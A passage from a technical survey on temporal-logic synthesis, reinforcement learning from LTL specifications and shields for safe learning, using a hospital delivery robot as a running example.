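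Rewriting X φ as X(¬end ∧ φ) and φ U ψ as φ U (¬end ∧ ψ), from the inside out, makes any LTLf formula safe for padding. The original formula is insensitive exactly when it agrees with its rewritten version on all padded traces, which an LTL reasoning tool can check. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali found that the usual templates for business processes and planning are very often insensitive, which may be why so few people had noticed the problem.

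Manna and Pnueli's alternative, repeating the last state forever, gives the wrong meaning to different formulas. GF dock keeps its LTLf meaning. But F(dock ∧ X dock), "the robot is at its dock for two steps in a row", becomes true of a robot that reaches its dock only in the last state, because the repetition adds the second step.

### Synthesis as a race to a good state

In LTLf synthesis, a strategy wins if every run it produces has a finite prefix that satisfies the formula. The robot may stop at the end of that prefix. An algorithm finds a winning strategy in four steps.

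1. It turns the formula into a nondeterministic finite automaton, which can be exponentially larger.
2. It makes the automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states the first automaton could be in, which can add a second exponential.
3. It treats the result, a *deterministic finite automaton* or DFA, as the board of a game in which the robot has to reach an accepting state once.
4. It works backwards from the accepting states, as an ATL model checker does. The robot wins if the initial state ends up in the collected set.

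The last step takes polynomial time in the size of the DFA. The worst case for the whole procedure is as bad as for LTL, since both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. In practice, step 2 is easier for finite traces. The method for making their automata deterministic is simple, while doing the same for automata on infinite traces is notoriously difficult. Every DFA also has a unique smallest equivalent that an algorithm can find quickly. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which the deterministic automaton was often only polynomially larger than the nondeterministic one.

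Suppose the delivery robot has to enter the ward, but not before it has permission: F ward ∧ (¬ward W permit). In each step, the robot first decides whether to be in the ward, and then staff decide whether to give permission. The DFA has four states, *waiting*, *permitted*, *done* and *violated*, and only *done* is accepting. The algorithm starts with *done* and adds *permitted*, because from there the robot can enter. It cannot add *waiting*, because staff can withhold permission whatever the robot does. Entering then leads to *violated*, and staying outside leads back to *waiting*. The task is unrealizable because staff may never give permission.

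Adding the assumption GF permit helps, but it is a formula about infinite traces. Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions* that this is unavoidable even for tasks that end, because there may be no limit on how many steps the environment needs. They treated assumptions of the forms GF α and FG α, where α mentions only propositions that the environment controls and can always make true. A robot cannot make such an assumption fail, so it cannot win by parking against the door. Their algorithm still solves the game on the DFA, and only the backward computation is more complicated. In their experiments, it solved more cases in less time than a tool for full LTL.

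Reaching an accepting state once is a weak requirement for a prohibition. The robot satisfies the goal G ¬ward after one step outside the ward, and the goal does not restrict what it does afterwards. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues therefore distinguished two uses of an LTLf formula Φ. The formula ∃Φ requires some prefix of an infinite run to satisfy Φ, which suits tasks, and ∀Φ requires every prefix to satisfy it, which suits standing rules.

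### Looking back from the last state

*Pure-past LTL*, or PPLTL, describes finite traces with past operators only and evaluates formulas at the last position. Besides Y, O and S, it uses H φ ("historically"), which is short for ¬O¬φ and means that φ has been true at every position so far. The rule that permission must come before entry is ¬ward W permit in LTLf, read from the first position, and H(ward → O permit) in PPLTL, read from the last. On a run in which the robot enters too early and gets permission one step later, the past formulas have these values:

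| Position | True propositions | O permit | H(ward → O permit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | false | true |
| 1 | ward | false | false |
| 2 | permit | true | false |

The formula is false at the last position, so the run breaks the rule. The LTLf formula is false too, because at position 1 the robot is in the ward and no permission has come.

The table also shows how to build the automaton. Each value depends only on the current propositions and the values one step earlier, so two bits of memory are enough. O permit is true if permit is true now or O permit was true one step earlier. The H-formula is true if it was true one step earlier and the current position obeys the rule. Of the four combinations of bits, the two in which the rule is already broken behave alike, which leaves the states *waiting*, *permitted* and *violated*. The LTLf formula gives the same three states after minimization.

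In general, a PPLTL formula with m subformulas needs at most one bit for each, so its DFA has at most about 2ᵐ states. An automaton for an LTLf formula reads the trace from the front, before the formula's claims about the future have been settled. A nondeterministic automaton guesses which of them will come true, and there are 2ᵐ possible guesses. A deterministic one has to track every guess that is still open, and there can be 2 to the power 2ᵐ sets of open guesses. For m = 4, the two bounds are 16 and 65,536. Synthesis for PPLTL is therefore EXPTIME-complete, one exponential below synthesis for LTLf.

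LTLf and PPLTL express the same properties, but translating a formula in either direction can make it at least exponentially longer. If a requirement has a short LTLf formula but only very long PPLTL ones, translating it to get a smaller automaton gains nothing.

### From finite prefixes back to endless runs

Some requirements have no end. A hospital wants its robot to keep returning to the dock, and the building keeps responding to the robot's actions for as long as the robot runs. Aminof and colleagues extended LTLf to such cases with the prefix conditions behind the 1990 hierarchy. Their logic LTLf+ puts one of four quantifiers in front of each LTLf formula and combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". The quantified formulas are ∀Φ, ∃Φ, ∀∃Φ ("infinitely many prefixes satisfy Φ") and ∃∀Φ ("all but finitely many prefixes satisfy Φ"). PPLTL+ does the same with pure-past formulas.

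| LTL | LTLf+ | PPLTL+ |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ward W permit | ∀(¬ward W permit) | ∀(ward → O permit) |
| F deliver | ∃(F deliver) | ∃ deliver |
| GF dock | ∀∃ F(last ∧ dock) | ∀∃ dock |
| FG ¬ward | ∃∀ F(last ∧ ¬ward) | ∃∀ ¬ward |
| G(call → F deliver) | ∀∃ G(call → F deliver) | ∀∃ ¬(¬deliver S (call ∧ ¬deliver)) |

In the last row, the part of the past formula inside the outer negation means that a call is pending. If the quantifier were ∀ instead of ∀∃, the LTLf+ formula would require every prefix to end with no call pending, so each delivery would have to come in the same step as its call.

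Both logics express exactly what LTL expresses, but their synthesis algorithms never have to determinize an automaton on infinite traces. They build a DFA for each quantified formula. For ∃, they modify the DFA so that a run that reaches an accepting state stays there, because one good prefix is enough, and for ∀ they do the same with rejecting states. They then combine all the DFAs into one game. The robot wins if the groups of states that the play visits infinitely often satisfy a Boolean condition taken from the formula. Solving the game takes time polynomial in its size and exponential in the number of quantified formulas.

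Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf+ and EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL+. PPLTL+ is as expressive as LTL, but its worst-case synthesis time is exponentially lower in the length of the formula. Some properties have exponentially shorter formulas in LTL and others in PPLTL+, so formula length alone does not explain the difference. Model checking takes exponential memory in the worst case for LTLf+, but only polynomial memory for LTL and PPLTL+.

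Aminof and colleagues proved that every LTL formula has an LTLf+ equivalent but gave no direct translation. Weinhuber and colleagues supplied one in 2026. It rewrites the formula into the normal form of Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, then translates each part in linear time. The difficult parts have the form GF σ, where σ is a guarantee. For example, if σ is call ∧ F deliver, then GF σ requires infinitely many calls that each get a delivery.

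- ∀∃σ is wrong. If the robot gets one call, makes one delivery and then does nothing, every prefix that contains both satisfies σ, although there was only one call.
- Counting only prefixes that *end* with a delivery after some call handles that run correctly. It fails if the robot gets one call and then delivers at every step, because infinitely many prefixes end with a delivery after the same call.
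- Counting only prefixes that end with the *first* delivery at or after some call works. Each call now accounts for at most one prefix, so there are infinitely many such prefixes exactly when infinitely many calls get a delivery.

The resulting formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but the automaton built from it stays within the doubly exponential bound for LTL. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented the translation. They expect that minimizing the intermediate DFAs will speed up LTL synthesis, but they left testing this to later work.

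### Obligations in practice

Experiments already exist for the obligation class, which consists of "and"/"or" combinations of safety and guarantee properties. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 obligation properties among 55 of Dwyer and colleagues' patterns. The game for this class has a simpler structure. For example, the formula F ward → F deliver depends on whether the robot has entered the ward and whether it has made a delivery. Each of these can change from false to true only once, so the verdict on the formula changes only a few times. Automata with this property, called *weak*, can be minimized almost as easily as DFAs, and a suitable algorithm can solve the game in time proportional to its size.

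The researchers tested four algorithms on a laptop, with a ten-minute limit per problem, against a solver for full LTLf+ and, where possible, an LTLf synthesis tool. In a benchmark about a binary counter, building the automata took most of the time, so all the algorithms did about equally well. On conjunctions of guarantees, the new algorithms were faster than the LTLf tool and solved more problems. The general solver was also faster than the LTLf tool. Both probably gained their advantage by building a separate automaton for each conjunct, since it disappeared when the researchers put all the conjuncts into one formula.

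The algorithm with the best theoretical bound did worst in most tests. It needs the game's strongly connected components (sets of states that can all reach one another), and computing them required a single description of all the moves, which often grew too large. In one family of problems, minimization removed about 99% of the states of the larger games but only about 12% of the bits used to encode them, so it had little effect on the running time. The experiments show that obligations need not take more computation than LTLf, but the formulas were artificial and all realizable, so the results don't show how the tools would perform on a real specification.

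### Goals that arrive during execution

A hospital robot seldom knows all its tasks in advance, and staff may give it a new goal while it is carrying out another. Planning for both from scratch would be wrong, because the robot may already have done half of the first goal. The new strategy has to complete the first goal counted from the start of the run and the second counted from now. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) solves this by keeping the DFA for each goal in memory and updating its current state at every step. When a goal arrives, the algorithm builds a DFA for that goal alone, combines it with the stored ones from their current states, and solves the resulting game. If there is no winning strategy, the method reports that the goals conflict but does not decide which one to give up.

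The alternative is to apply formula progression, as monitors do, to the old goal. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer, but De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues proved that this does not add a third exponential to the total computation, because the smallest automaton for the rewritten formula is never larger than the one for the original. But recomputing the automaton for every new goal is slow. On a benchmark in which an agent keeps a plant alive, with a limit of one hour per instance, the method with stored automata added all 30 goals at an average of 9 seconds each, while progression added 19 at an average of 155 seconds. On an eight-bit counter, the method with stored automata added 19 goals and progression added 10. With nine bits, neither method added any.

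The algorithm is also stricter than the problem's definition, which allows different prefixes to satisfy different goals. The combined game requires all the automata to accept at the same moment. This makes no difference for goals such as F deliver, which stay satisfied once a delivery has happened. But if one goal is to end at the dock, F(last ∧ dock), and the other is to end in the ward, F(last ∧ ward), a robot could satisfy them one after the other, yet the algorithm classifies them as conflicting. Making the accepting states permanent, as LTLf+ does for ∃, would remove the discrepancy. The stricter reading is the right one if the robot is to stop only once, with every goal satisfied at that moment.

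## Learning a policy from a formula, 2014 to 2024

Synthesis requires a complete description of the moves the robot and its environment can make. Engineers may have a floor plan of the hospital without knowing how often the lift comes or how often a wheel slips. Reinforcement learning does not need these numbers in advance, but it needs a reward for each step, and rewards chosen by hand often fail to capture what the designer wanted. From 2014, researchers tried to derive the rewards from an LTL formula instead.

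The model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has finitely many states and actions, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A *policy* chooses the actions and so turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every LTL formula holds with a definite probability. The best policy maximizes this probability. For GF dock, a robot that docks once an hour on every run is therefore better than one that docks every minute but breaks down permanently on one run in ten.

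### The product of robot and automaton

Suppose the robot has to visit the east wing and later the west wing, written F(east ∧ F west). When it stands in the corridor, the right move depends on whether it has already been in the east wing. An automaton for the formula records this in its state, so the learner runs the automaton alongside the robot and treats the pair as one larger MDP, the *product*. Each product state (s, q) combines a robot state s and an automaton state q. When the robot acts, s changes with the probabilities of the original MDP, and q changes according to the propositions true in s. With 100 robot states and three automaton states, the product has 300 states.

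The learner can explore the product without knowing P, because it observes each new robot state and computes the next automaton state. A policy that depends only on the current product state is equivalent to a finite-memory policy in the hospital.

The remaining step is to choose rewards in the product. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) derived these rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ), where Gᵢ and Bᵢ are sets of states. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind. The automaton for FG ¬ward needs only two states, *outside* and *inside*, and the single pair G = {outside}, B = {inside}.

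For each pair in turn, the learner receives a positive reward in Gᵢ, a negative reward in Bᵢ and nothing elsewhere. It maximizes the *discounted* sum of rewards, in which a reward n steps in the future is multiplied by γⁿ, for some discount factor γ below 1. With γ close to 1, the learner should favor visiting Gᵢ infinitely often, and a large enough penalty should keep it from visiting Bᵢ infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then maximizing the rewards produces such a policy for some choice of pair, discount factor and penalty. They tried the method on a grid world and a network of traffic intersections.

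Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem is wrong. They showed that the algorithm may miss optimal policies and may underestimate the probability of satisfying the formula. One weakness, as a small example shows, is that the learner works with a single pair at a time.

1. The robot must eventually settle in one of the two wings, FG east ∨ FG west. The automaton has one pair for each wing.
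2. A lift first takes the robot to the east or the west wing, each with probability ½. After that, the robot can stay in its wing or keep moving between the wing and the corridor next to it.
3. A robot that stays where it is satisfies the formula on every run.
4. The rewards for the east pair penalize every step in the west wing and every step in the corridor equally. If the lift takes the robot west, all policies therefore earn the same, and wandering forever is as good as settling.
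5. A policy that is optimal for the east pair may thus satisfy the formula on only half the runs. The west pair has the same defect in the east wing.

### Automata that guess once

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a Büchi automaton, which has no states to avoid and accepts any run with infinitely many accepting steps. Deterministic Büchi automata cover only the recurrence class, which excludes FG ¬ward. Nondeterministic ones cover all of LTL, but some of their choices depend on later steps in the run, and a policy must act before those steps occur.

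A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton lies in between. Its states fall into two parts. All accepting steps are in the second part, which is deterministic and which the automaton never leaves. For FG ¬ward, the automaton starts in *watching*, where it can stay whatever the robot does. At any time it may move to *committed*. From then on, every step outside the ward is accepting, and a step into the ward leads to *failed*. In the product, the move to *committed* becomes an extra action, by which the robot in effect declares that it will not enter the ward again. The robot can take this action as late as it likes, as long as it eventually takes it.

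*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same automata, on the grounds that the Rabin condition is hard, and perhaps impossible, to turn into a reward.

The second step was to replace the condition "infinitely many accepting steps" with the goal of reaching a target state. After every accepting step, the modified product ends the run in the target state with probability 1 − λ, where λ is slightly below 1, and the learner maximizes the probability of reaching that state. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches it with probability 1, and a run with only n accepting steps reaches it with probability 1 − λⁿ, which is close to zero if λ is close enough to 1.

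How close λ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose one charger wears out the robot's battery after exactly 100 visits to the dock, and another is faulty from the start with probability 0.4 and otherwise lasts forever. The first satisfies GF dock with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.6. With λ = 0.99, a robot using the first charger reaches the target with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.63, which is more than 0.6, so the learner chooses the first charger. It chooses the second only if λ is above about 0.991, or above about 0.9991 if the battery lasts for 1,000 visits.

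Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used two discount factors instead of a target state. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts the future by γ₁. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ₂, which is closer to 1. If γ₂ were exactly 1, a run with n accepting visits would earn 1 − γ₁ⁿ, the same quantity as before. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, arrived at a similar scheme starting from their own target-state method, in which the reward usually came very late and training needed long episodes. Rewarding each accepting step gives the learner earlier feedback.

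### Discounting and the quick gamble

A simpler scheme gives a fixed reward for success and discounts every step by the same γ. Suppose the robot has two routes to a patient and the requirement is F deliver. On the short route, it delivers at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck and never delivers. On the long route, it always delivers at step 10, so the long route is better.

If a delivery at step t earns a reward of γᵗ, the short route is worth 0.9γ on average and the long route is worth γ¹⁰. The long route is worth more only if γ⁹ > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.988.

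| γ | Short route, 0.9γ | Long route, γ¹⁰ | Certain delivery loses to the short route from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.904 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.990 | 107 |

Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this example, but the last column shows that the gamble has the higher value when the safe route takes twelve steps, or 107 steps with γ = 0.999. For any fixed discount factor, a long enough safe route has a lower value than the gamble. The scheme with two discount factors has the same problem, because γ₂ reduces the value of a long route before the first accepting state.

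A designer who knew the length of every route could calculate a suitable γ. But the time to success may depend on unknown probabilities, such as the chance that the lift comes at any given step. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no discounted rewards fixed before the probabilities are known can guarantee, in every environment, that every optimal policy is also a best policy for F deliver. The result covers *reward machines*, which are automata that read the run and give rewards that depend on their current state, as well as rewards with unlimited memory.

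1. Take one action that leads straight to the goal and another that leads to a waiting room. If nobody ever leaves the waiting room, the rewards must make the first action worth more, by some margin.
2. Now let the robot leave the waiting room for the goal with a tiny probability at each step. It still gets there eventually with probability 1. But for a very long time the run looks exactly like one that never leaves, and discounting makes everything after that nearly worthless. The value of the second action therefore hardly changes.
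3. Let the first action fail with a tiny probability as well. Its value hardly changes either, so it still comes out ahead, although only the second action is now certain to succeed.

### Two buttons and the finitary theorem

A learner that maximizes the right quantity still has to find out which actions are good. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked for which formulas a learner can be guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy. Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which the user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every MDP, using a number of sampled steps at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and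 actions.

They proved that a formula is learnable in this sense exactly when it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps within which every trace either satisfies or violates it. The finitary formulas are those that express both a safety property and a guarantee property. F deliver expresses only a guarantee property, G ¬ward expresses only a safety property, and GF dock and G(call → F deliver) express neither, so none of the four is learnable.

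Suppose the robot stands between two buttons, and each press almost always does nothing. With probability 0.001 per press, one button opens the door to the patient, and the other permanently locks the robot in a storeroom. The robot does not know which button is which. The requirement is F deliver, and the robot makes its delivery as soon as the door opens. Always pressing the button that opens the door satisfies the requirement with probability 1, and always pressing the other satisfies it with probability 0.

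If the robot tries each button 100 times, the chance that nothing happens in any of the 200 trials is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The robot then has no evidence to distinguish the buttons and can only guess. Suppose a second hospital is identical except that the buttons are swapped. Any policy's success probabilities in the two hospitals add up to 1, because the robot eventually reaches either the patient or the storeroom, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. In at least one of the hospitals, the learner's chance of finding a nearly optimal policy is therefore at most 1 − 0.82/2, or 59%.

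The same calculation gives a lower bound on the number of samples. If p is the probability that a press has an effect, N samples show nothing with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the learner fails at least half the time in one of the hospitals. To keep the failure probability below δ, it needs (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples when p = 0.001, 23,000 when p = 0.0001, and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Since p may be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every hospital. Letting the learner jump to any state and sample from there does not help, because the proof also covers that case.

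Yang and colleagues extended the result to every formula that is not finitary by keeping the buttons and changing the propositions. If a formula does not express a guarantee, some endless loop satisfies it, but the run can leave the loop after any number of rounds and violate the formula. If it does not express a safety property, the same holds with satisfying and violating swapped. For GF dock, the robot can wait at its dock, where one button keeps it there and the other eventually locks it away. As before, the best policy for the formula is the best policy for the buttons.

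They also ran the algorithms of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. on a small MDP of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For every value of p, the chance of learning a good policy eventually rose towards 1, but smaller values required more samples. An engineer who does not know p therefore cannot tell from these results how many samples are enough.

### Why a deadline helps

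Suppose instead that the door has to open within ten steps. With p = 0.001, the right button succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.01, and the wrong one never does. The best and worst policies differ by only 0.01, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.05 may press either button. If p were 0.1, the right button would succeed with probability 0.65 and the choice would matter. But then the learner would almost certainly see the door open, because the chance of it never opening in 100 ten-step trials of each button is less than one in a billion. With a deadline, an event too rare to show up in the samples is also too rare to affect the result.

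In the proof for finitary formulas, the learner maximizes a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, a problem for which a PAC algorithm already existed.

A requirement can set a deadline for each task and still not be finitary. "Every call is followed by a delivery within ten steps" is a safety property, but calls can keep coming forever, so the theorem rules out a guarantee for it. To get a guarantee, the designer has to limit the whole requirement, for instance to the first 1,000 steps of a shift. Some researchers have used more compact languages than LTL for such requirements.

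Other ways around the theorem require more knowledge of the MDP or accept a weaker guarantee. If the engineer knows a lower limit on all the nonzero probabilities in the MDP, the learner can determine when it has sampled enough. In the example, knowing that p is at least 0.001 would make the formula above a usable target. An algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues takes a time budget and returns a policy with the smallest ε it can certify, which may be 1 and therefore provide no useful guarantee.

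The last way is to accept a stand-in objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) showed in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that runs with a long enough common prefix receive nearly the same score. Discounted rewards have this property because distant rewards hardly count, and so does the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues at fixed discount factors. The score of an LTL formula is 1 or 0, so it is continuous only if the formula is finitary. For example, two runs can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1 on F deliver.

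Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, and attributed this to a lack of *robustness*. If a robot that waits at the top of the stairs never falls, waiting satisfies G ¬fall with probability 1. If it falls with probability one in a million per step, waiting satisfies the formula with probability 0. A tiny error in an estimated probability can therefore change a policy's value from 1 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for falling, the same error would change the expected reward by only about 0.0001.

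### From formulas to average rewards

Discounting shrinks later rewards, so an obvious alternative is to use the average reward per step over the infinite run. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for simple reachability and safety properties. For F deliver, the reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first delivery, so the expected average reward equals the probability of a delivery.

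GF dock is harder, because an average depends on how often the robot docks. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit, a robot that docks at every second step but breaks down at the start with probability 0.1 averages 0.45, while one that reliably docks at every hundredth step averages 0.01. A machine with memory could give a reward of 1 at each of the 100 steps after a visit. The reliable robot would then average 1, but one that reliably docks once in 10,000 steps would average only 0.01 and score below a frequent but unreliable one. Alur and colleagues proved that every machine that takes only the propositions as input fails in this way, because it has finitely many states and some reliable robot docks too rarely to score above an unreliable one.

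They left open whether a machine could succeed if it also saw the states and actions of the MDP, and whether changing the MDP along with the rewards would help. They also left open whether any algorithm could at least converge to an optimal policy for every LTL formula.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, published in 2024, answered yes to the first and third questions. The machine needs some memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once and otherwise drives in a loop. Without memory, the machine gives the same rewards for the loop whether or not the car has made its visit, so a car that never refuels has the same long-run average reward as one that does.

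The translation uses the *end components* of the product, parts in which the robot can stay forever and reach every state from every other. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in some end component, and it satisfies the formula if the states it keeps visiting meet the automaton's condition. The machine cannot give a reward of 1 for each step in a component where satisfaction is possible. For GF dock, the corridor and the dock may form such a component, and a robot that stayed in the corridor forever would collect the full reward without satisfying the formula.

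The machine therefore fixes one action for each state of the component so that following these actions satisfies the formula. In the corridor the action might be "go to the dock", and at the dock "go to the corridor". The robot earns 1 per step until it deviates from this plan, and nothing from then on. The average reward of every run is thus 1 or 0, however rarely the plan visits the dock.

Finding these components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the possible transitions are also unknown, the machine records every transition that occurs and computes the components from those. When a new one occurs, the machine revises the plan, and a robot that had lost its reward can earn it again. A run that earns 1 forever repeats its actions infinitely often, so every transition those actions can cause occurs with probability 1, and the plan is then correct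 for the real MDP as well.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that, with this machine, no policy has an average reward above its probability of satisfying the formula. It also proves that for every policy, there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's probability of satisfying the formula. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum probability, and a policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum also satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the maximum. However, the machine's size grows exponentially because it has a state for every set of transitions that it might have recorded.

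### Learning without a known stopping point

The paper also gives an algorithm that learns these average rewards by solving a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The proof shows that, also with probability 1, the policy from every round after a certain point is exactly optimal. The translation extends this result to every LTL formula.

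This does not contradict the convergence theorem for finitary formulas, which guarantees that the learner eventually stops making mistakes but does not bound how long that takes. A robot that keeps trying both buttons will, with probability 1, eventually see one of them do something, and from then on it knows which to press. But no one can say in advance how many trials this will take, and an engineer who stops after a million uneventful trials has no evidence for either button.

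| Objective | Best policies also best for the formula, whatever the probabilities | Good policy from a number of samples known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A finitary formula itself | yes | yes |
| A non-finitary formula itself | yes | no |
| Discounted stand-in with fixed factors | not in general | yes |
| Average-reward machine of 2024 | yes | no |

The "no" in the last row follows from the second row. A nearly optimal policy for the average reward is also nearly optimal for the formula, so a PAC algorithm for average rewards would yield one for every LTL formula. The translation changes what the robot maximizes, but the robot still has to observe rare events before it can take them into account.

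Later work has kept to guarantees in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses a more direct method that avoids average rewards. Its algorithm learns in stages to reach a set of states, refining cautious estimates of the transition probabilities as it goes. Each stage has a PAC guarantee, and the policies become optimal in the limit. Because satisfying an LTL formula reduces to reaching accepting end components of the product, a method for reachability also gives one for LTL.

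The 2024 result assumes finitely many states, all of which the robot can observe. A robot that sees the hospital through a camera meets neither condition, so the theorem does not cover the neural policies that other researchers have trained to follow formulas as instructions. Even if training converges to an optimal policy for ¬ward W permit, the robot may enter the ward without permission many times during training unless a separate program, called a *shield*, blocks the action.

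## Shields and neural policies that follow formulas, 2017 to 2026

A shield is a program that checks each action of a learning agent and blocks the unsafe ones, during training and afterwards. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields for reactive systems in 2015, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning. The paper's algorithm computes the shield in advance from a temporal formula and a rough model of the environment. It never examines the policy, so the same shield works whether the policy is a small table of actions or a large neural network.

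### A shield for the ward

Suppose the ward lies at the bottom of a short ramp. From the corridor, the robot can wait or drive onto the ramp. On the ramp, it can drive on into the ward or try to reverse, but the floor is smooth, so it may slide into the ward anyway. Staff may give permission at any time or never. An engineer takes five steps to build a shield for ¬ward W permit.

1. Turn the formula into a *safety automaton*, which has the states *waiting*, *permitted* and *violated*. A run satisfies the formula if it never reaches *violated*.
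2. Describe the environment by a second automaton, the *abstraction*. It lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities.
3. Combine the two into a game. Each game state pairs a place with a state of the safety automaton. The robot chooses an action, and the environment chooses one of the possible outcomes, including whether staff give permission. The robot loses if the play reaches *violated*.
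4. Solve the game. Start with all states except the violated ones, and keep removing any state in which every action could lead to a removed state. The states that remain are the *winning region*.
5. Allow an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

| Place | Automaton state | In the winning region? | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | waiting | yes | wait |
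| ramp | waiting | no | none is safe |
| corridor | permitted | yes | all |
| ramp | permitted | yes | all |
| ward | permitted | yes | all |

Step 4 removes the ramp without permission, because both actions there can end in the ward. The corridor without permission remains, because the robot can wait there. The shield therefore stops the robot one step before the ramp. A simpler filter that blocked only the step into the ward would let the robot onto the ramp, where it has no safe action.

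Alshiekh and colleagues give a numerical example of such planning, a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank can therefore gain 6 liters before an opened valve may close again, and lose 3 before a closed valve may reopen. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters, and from closing until it holds at least 4.

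A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let the agent choose and replace the choice only if it is unsafe. In both cases it interferes as little as the model permits, blocking an action only if there is some environment that fits the model in which the action would risk a violation, whatever the agent did next. The shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges, provided it can observe the shield's state. For example, the delivery robot has to know whether it has already received permission.

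### Safety properties and sound models

The method needs a safety property because staying in the winning region is not enough to satisfy other kinds of formula. For G(call → F deliver), a shield could keep the robot out of a storeroom that it can never leave. But the shield would not stop the robot from waiting at its dock forever, because the robot would still be in the winning region. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, and a shield can then force the robot to set off in time, as long as the model guarantees that it can arrive.

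The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do. If the corridor floor is as smooth as the ramp and the model leaves this out, the robot can slide from the corridor into the ward even though the shield approved every action. Alshiekh and colleagues count any game state as won for the shield once the environment has done something the model excludes. The shield then allows every action, so an engineer would want it to raise an alarm as well. The shield also relies on the propositions being correct, so if a faulty sensor reports a permission nobody gave, the shield will let the robot into the ward.

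A model that allows too many outcomes is sound, but it makes the shield restrictive. If the model allowed the robot to slide into the ward from anywhere, the robot would have no winning position, and no shield could protect the ward. A software agent that uses the open internet has the same problem, because a sound model of its environment would have to allow almost any outcome.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in every case where they report a time.

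- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting walls. In one world it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and in the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded agents ever collected negative rewards.
- **Driving.** A car controlled by a neural network learned to drive around a block. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
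- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and may not surface without divers while it still has enough. The shielded agent obeyed both rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one.
- **Water tank.** Agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

In the grid world with the opponent, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions for the shield and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. The shield took the first safe action in the ranking. Without a penalty, however, training does not discourage the network from proposing unsafe actions. Even with a penalty, Alshiekh and colleagues could not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. The safety guarantee therefore covers the network and shield together, so the shield has to stay on after training.

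### What Atari agents do without a shield

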